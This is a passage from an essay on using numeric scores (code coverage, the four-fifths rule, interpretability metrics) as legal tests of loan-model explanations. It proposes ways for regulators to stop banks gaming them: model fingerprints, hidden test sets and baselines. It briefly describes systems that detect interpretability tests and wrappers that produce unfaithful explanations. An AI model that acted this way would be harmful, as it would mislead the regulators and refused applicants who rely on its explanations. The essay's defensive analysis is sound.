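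Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, checked whether tests with higher coverage find more faults. They drew 31,000 random sets of tests from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs. They introduced thousands of small artificial faults into the code and counted how many each set detected. Larger sets tend to cover more code and find more faults, so the researchers also compared sets of equal size. This cut the correlation between coverage and fault detection from at least 0.80 to almost zero for one program, Joda Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for another, Apache POI. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than simple ones.

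Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that coverage helps to find untested code but is a poor target, and that the aviation requirement may raise costs without improving quality. The conclusion about aviation is less well supported. Aviation requires full coverage, but their test sets rarely reached very high coverage, and some earlier studies had found a link between coverage and test effectiveness only near the top of the coverage range. None of the five programs they tested was aviation software.

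Holmes later joined a team that criticised comparisons between random sets of equal size. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, give the example of a fault that 23 of 6,068 tests detect. A random tenth of those tests will include at least one of the 23 about 91% of the time. Almost every set therefore finds the fault, and the correlation can't exceed 0.56 even if the measure is perfect. (This arithmetic applies most directly to studies of single real faults, and the 2014 study counted many artificial ones.)

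The team instead built test sets by adding a test only if it covered something new. These sets were better at detecting 231 real faults than random sets of the same size. But when the team looked for the fewest tests that would keep full coverage, the sets they found were much worse at detecting faults. Coverage therefore seems useful when people write tests for other reasons, but much less so when they try to reach a required figure with as little effort as possible. A bank that had to meet a minimum comprehensiveness score would have a similar incentive.

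Researchers can study test coverage by planting faults in software and counting how many the tests find. A regulator could do something similar by training a loan model to refuse applicants from certain postcodes, running the bank's explanation method on it, and checking whether the explanations mention the postcode. The regulator could also check whether the score falls when an explanation leaves the postcode out. This would test the method and the score, but not the explanations of the bank's own model.

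### The four-fifths rule

The US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, contain a simple ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.70. Enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four fifths (0.80) as evidence of adverse impact, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024).

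Chance has a large effect on this ratio when there are few applicants. If 20 men and 20 women apply and each has a 50% chance of being hired, the ratio for women will fall below 0.80 about 23% of the time. With 500 of each, the probability is well under 0.1%. A single decision can also change the result. If the employer hires 10 of the 20 men and 8 of the 20 women, the ratio is exactly 0.80 and the employer passes, but hiring one woman fewer lowers it to 0.70. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) also gave reasons for caution in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*.

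Investigators use the ratio to decide which hiring practices to examine. Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant, and a ratio above 0.80 may count if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. Even a clear disparity doesn't by itself prove a violation, because the employer can still show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

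The rule's future has been in doubt since June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the guidelines unconstitutional. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), objects that employers can face liability for unequal results without regard to their likely intent, which pushes them to make decisions by race. The opinion doesn't change Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, and applicants can still sue over disparate impact (Zheliabovskii, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the final rule rescinding them was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that other agencies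 could keep applying the guidelines. The EEOC does not appear to have published the final rule by early December.

The incentive described in the constitutional argument matters for any pass mark, however courts rule on that argument. An employer with a flawed aptitude test can reach a ratio of 0.80 either by replacing the test or by keeping it and adjusting who gets hired.

### What made the numbers usable

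| Number | What it counts | Procedure | Who checks | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | Grams of a pollutant | Set driving pattern, plus road tests | Manufacturer, then regulator | Well established |
| MC/DC | Conditions that tests have exercised | Precise definition, automated tools | Someone other than the code's author | Disputed |
| Four-fifths ratio | People hired and people who applied | Simple division | Employer, then agencies and courts | Direct measure of unequal results, but their legal meaning is disputed |
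| Interpretability scores | Changes in output, correct predictions or matching behaviour | Many versions, with different results | Usually researchers or the developer | Mostly untested |

The emissions limit has the strongest case in every column of the table, yet it was the one that a manufacturer, Volkswagen, evaded for years. The test measured a physical quantity by a fixed procedure, so its results were repeatable, but they did not represent normal driving. It helped that outsiders could measure the same quantity under conditions Volkswagen had not prepared for.

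The main weakness of interpretability scores as legal tests is the lack of evidence linking them to harm. Nitrogen oxides harm people at known concentrations, but nobody has shown that a bank wrongs fewer applicants when its comprehensiveness score rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Colin and colleagues found that explanations with better deletion scores were not more useful to people. A regulator could study the link by comparing banks' scores with how often applicants successfully challenge refusals.

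### Safeguards for a compliance test

The bank could deposit a copy of its model, and the inspector could record the copy's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. She could later check that the model making decisions is the one she tested. This would prevent the bank from passing with one model and using another, and would show when an update has made the result out of date. The deposit should include everything that turns an application into a decision and an explanation, because a copy of only the network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, would miss a wrapper, which is code around the network. Even a complete deposit would not have caught Volkswagen, because the cars it sold had the same software that passed the test.

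An inspector can make it harder for the bank to train for the test by choosing the test applications herself and keeping them secret. She could also publish a practice set and compare the two results. If the bank scores 0.80 on the practice set and 0.50 on the hidden one, it has probably tuned its system to the practice set. But if every altered application has blank fields, the bank can still tell that a test is under way. To prevent this, she would need realistic replacement values or the pairs of real applications described above. She would also need new inputs for each round, since the bank can record whatever its system receives.

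**Baselines.** A score means little until the inspector knows what a worthless explanation would get. For a deletion test, she can score randomly chosen features, just as Chen and colleagues compared their test sets with random ones of equal size. For a simulatability test, she needs an explanation that leaks the answer and nothing else, as well as a sensible one from a model that knows nothing about the bank's. Suppose a simulator's accuracy is:

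- 70% with no explanation
- 76% with an explanation that only reveals the labels
- 79% with an explanation borrowed from another model
- 82% with the bank's own explanation

The bank could advertise a gain of 12 points, but only 3 of them depend on information specific to its model, so a pass mark should apply to those 3. Comparing against the random baseline would still not detect a wrapper that reacts only to the features the bank names.

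**Lower confidence bounds.** The four-fifths rule excuses some bad results from small samples. A compliance test could put the burden the other way by requiring the lower end of the bank's margin of error to clear the pass mark. Suppose the inspector checks whether each refusal notice names a factor whose correction would reverse the refusal, and the law requires 80% of notices to do so. If p is the observed share and n the number of notices, the one-sided 95% bound is approximately

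lower bound = p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If 43 of 50 notices pass, p is 86% but the bound is 78%, so the bank fails. If 344 of 400 pass, p is still 86% but the bound is 83%, so the bank passes. A small lender with few refusals might be unable to pass however good its notices were, so a law would need some provision for such lenders.

The formula covers only the chance variation in which notices the inspector drew. If results also vary between laboratories with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the bound for 400 notices falls from 83% to just over 80%. Testing more notices at one laboratory can't remove the uncertainty caused by differences between laboratories. Repeated searches can likewise return different circuits, so a bound for a circuit score would have to include that variation.

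A bank should have to reach the minimum score on every test, not just on average, so that it has less to gain from gaming one of them. The tests also have to work differently from each other. Inozemtseva and Holmes found correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 between their three kinds of code coverage, so requiring all three would have added little information. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have a similar weakness, because one wrapper can raise both.

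Adding tests also makes honest firms fail more often. If a good bank has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 59% chance of passing all five. Shanklin and colleagues proved that some scores conflict by design, so the regulator has to choose tests that measure the same legal claim before combining them.

### TRACE and its own index

In *TRACE*, Pathak (October 2026) proposed an index that a firm could use to monitor its explanations continuously. Each explanation gets a quality score. Half the weight goes to how much of the prediction the top eight SHAP features account for, 30% to how closely SHAP and LIME agree in ranking features, and 20% to how stable explanations of similar decisions are from week to week. The Explainability Debt Score is the share of sampled decisions for which no available method reaches the required quality, so lower is better.

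The case study is a fraud detector that handles 50,000 transactions a day. Over a year its score rose from 0.11 to 0.23 while its accuracy stayed at about 98%, so a firm that monitored only accuracy would not notice its explanations getting worse. Pathak's headline claim, that the method predicted six months ahead when the score would breach a limit of 0.25, is weaker because the score was still 0.23 on the day of the audit. The prediction also relies on a reported rise of 0.008 a week, more than three times the average rise in the paper's own table.

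The thresholds came from four weeks of consultation among the compliance team, outside lawyers, technical staff and business managers, not from evidence about harm. None of the three parts of the quality score tests whether the explanation is faithful. SHAP and LIME could agree closely and consistently on a false account of a manipulated model. The formula also counts only the best explanation for each decision, so adding another method can lower a firm's debt score but never raise it.

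Pathak acknowledges that firms might improve their index scores without improving anything else. Pathak cites the manipulations by Slack and colleagues, but leaves to future research whether TRACE is open to something equivalent. Pathak considers the agreement and stability parts the most vulnerable, and the problem especially important if the index becomes a formal compliance measure.

### A statute, a standard or a duty to report

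A pass mark in a statute gives banks the most certainty, and a firm can't lobby a regulator to relax it quietly. But only the legislature can correct it, and a simulatability mark set for one simulator could be wrong within months, when a stronger simulator replaces it. Statutes are better suited to rules that don't depend on the current technology. The Clean Air Act bans defeat devices, the legal term for software like Volkswagen's, and a similar ban on systems that detect interpretability tests wouldn't need a pass mark.

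An updatable standard lets specialists change the number and the procedure together. The US aviation regulator, for example, accepts DO-178C as one way for developers to show compliance but lets them propose another. But a standard open to revision may not change often. RTCA published DO-178B in 1992 and replaced it with DO-178C in 2011, and both versions require MC/DC at the highest level. An interpretability standard revised only every 19 years would be out of date for most of that time.

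A flexible standard is also easier to abolish. The EEOC can withdraw its part of the four-fifths guidelines without a vote in Congress, but disparate-impact liability would remain because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. A legislature that wants explanations to stay accurate under any government could put a duty of accuracy in the statute and leave the measurement to a standard.

The third option is to make firms report their scores without requiring them to reach a particular level. US employers already report workforce data in a similar way. The EEO-1 report gives the number of employees by job category, sex, and race or ethnicity, and has no pass mark. Requiring firms to report interpretability scores could supply the evidence needed to set a pass mark, including how much scores vary between laboratories and whether they are related to successful complaints. The regulator would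 still have to prescribe the procedure, or each bank could report whichever version of the score made it look best. She would also have to check some of the results herself, because Volkswagen's laboratory figures were accurate but its cars behaved differently on the road.

A duty to report scores would help a refused applicant less than a pass mark would, because she could read her bank's average score but could not use it to show that her own refusal notice was wrong. The duty also may not last. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the EEO-1 and five related reports.
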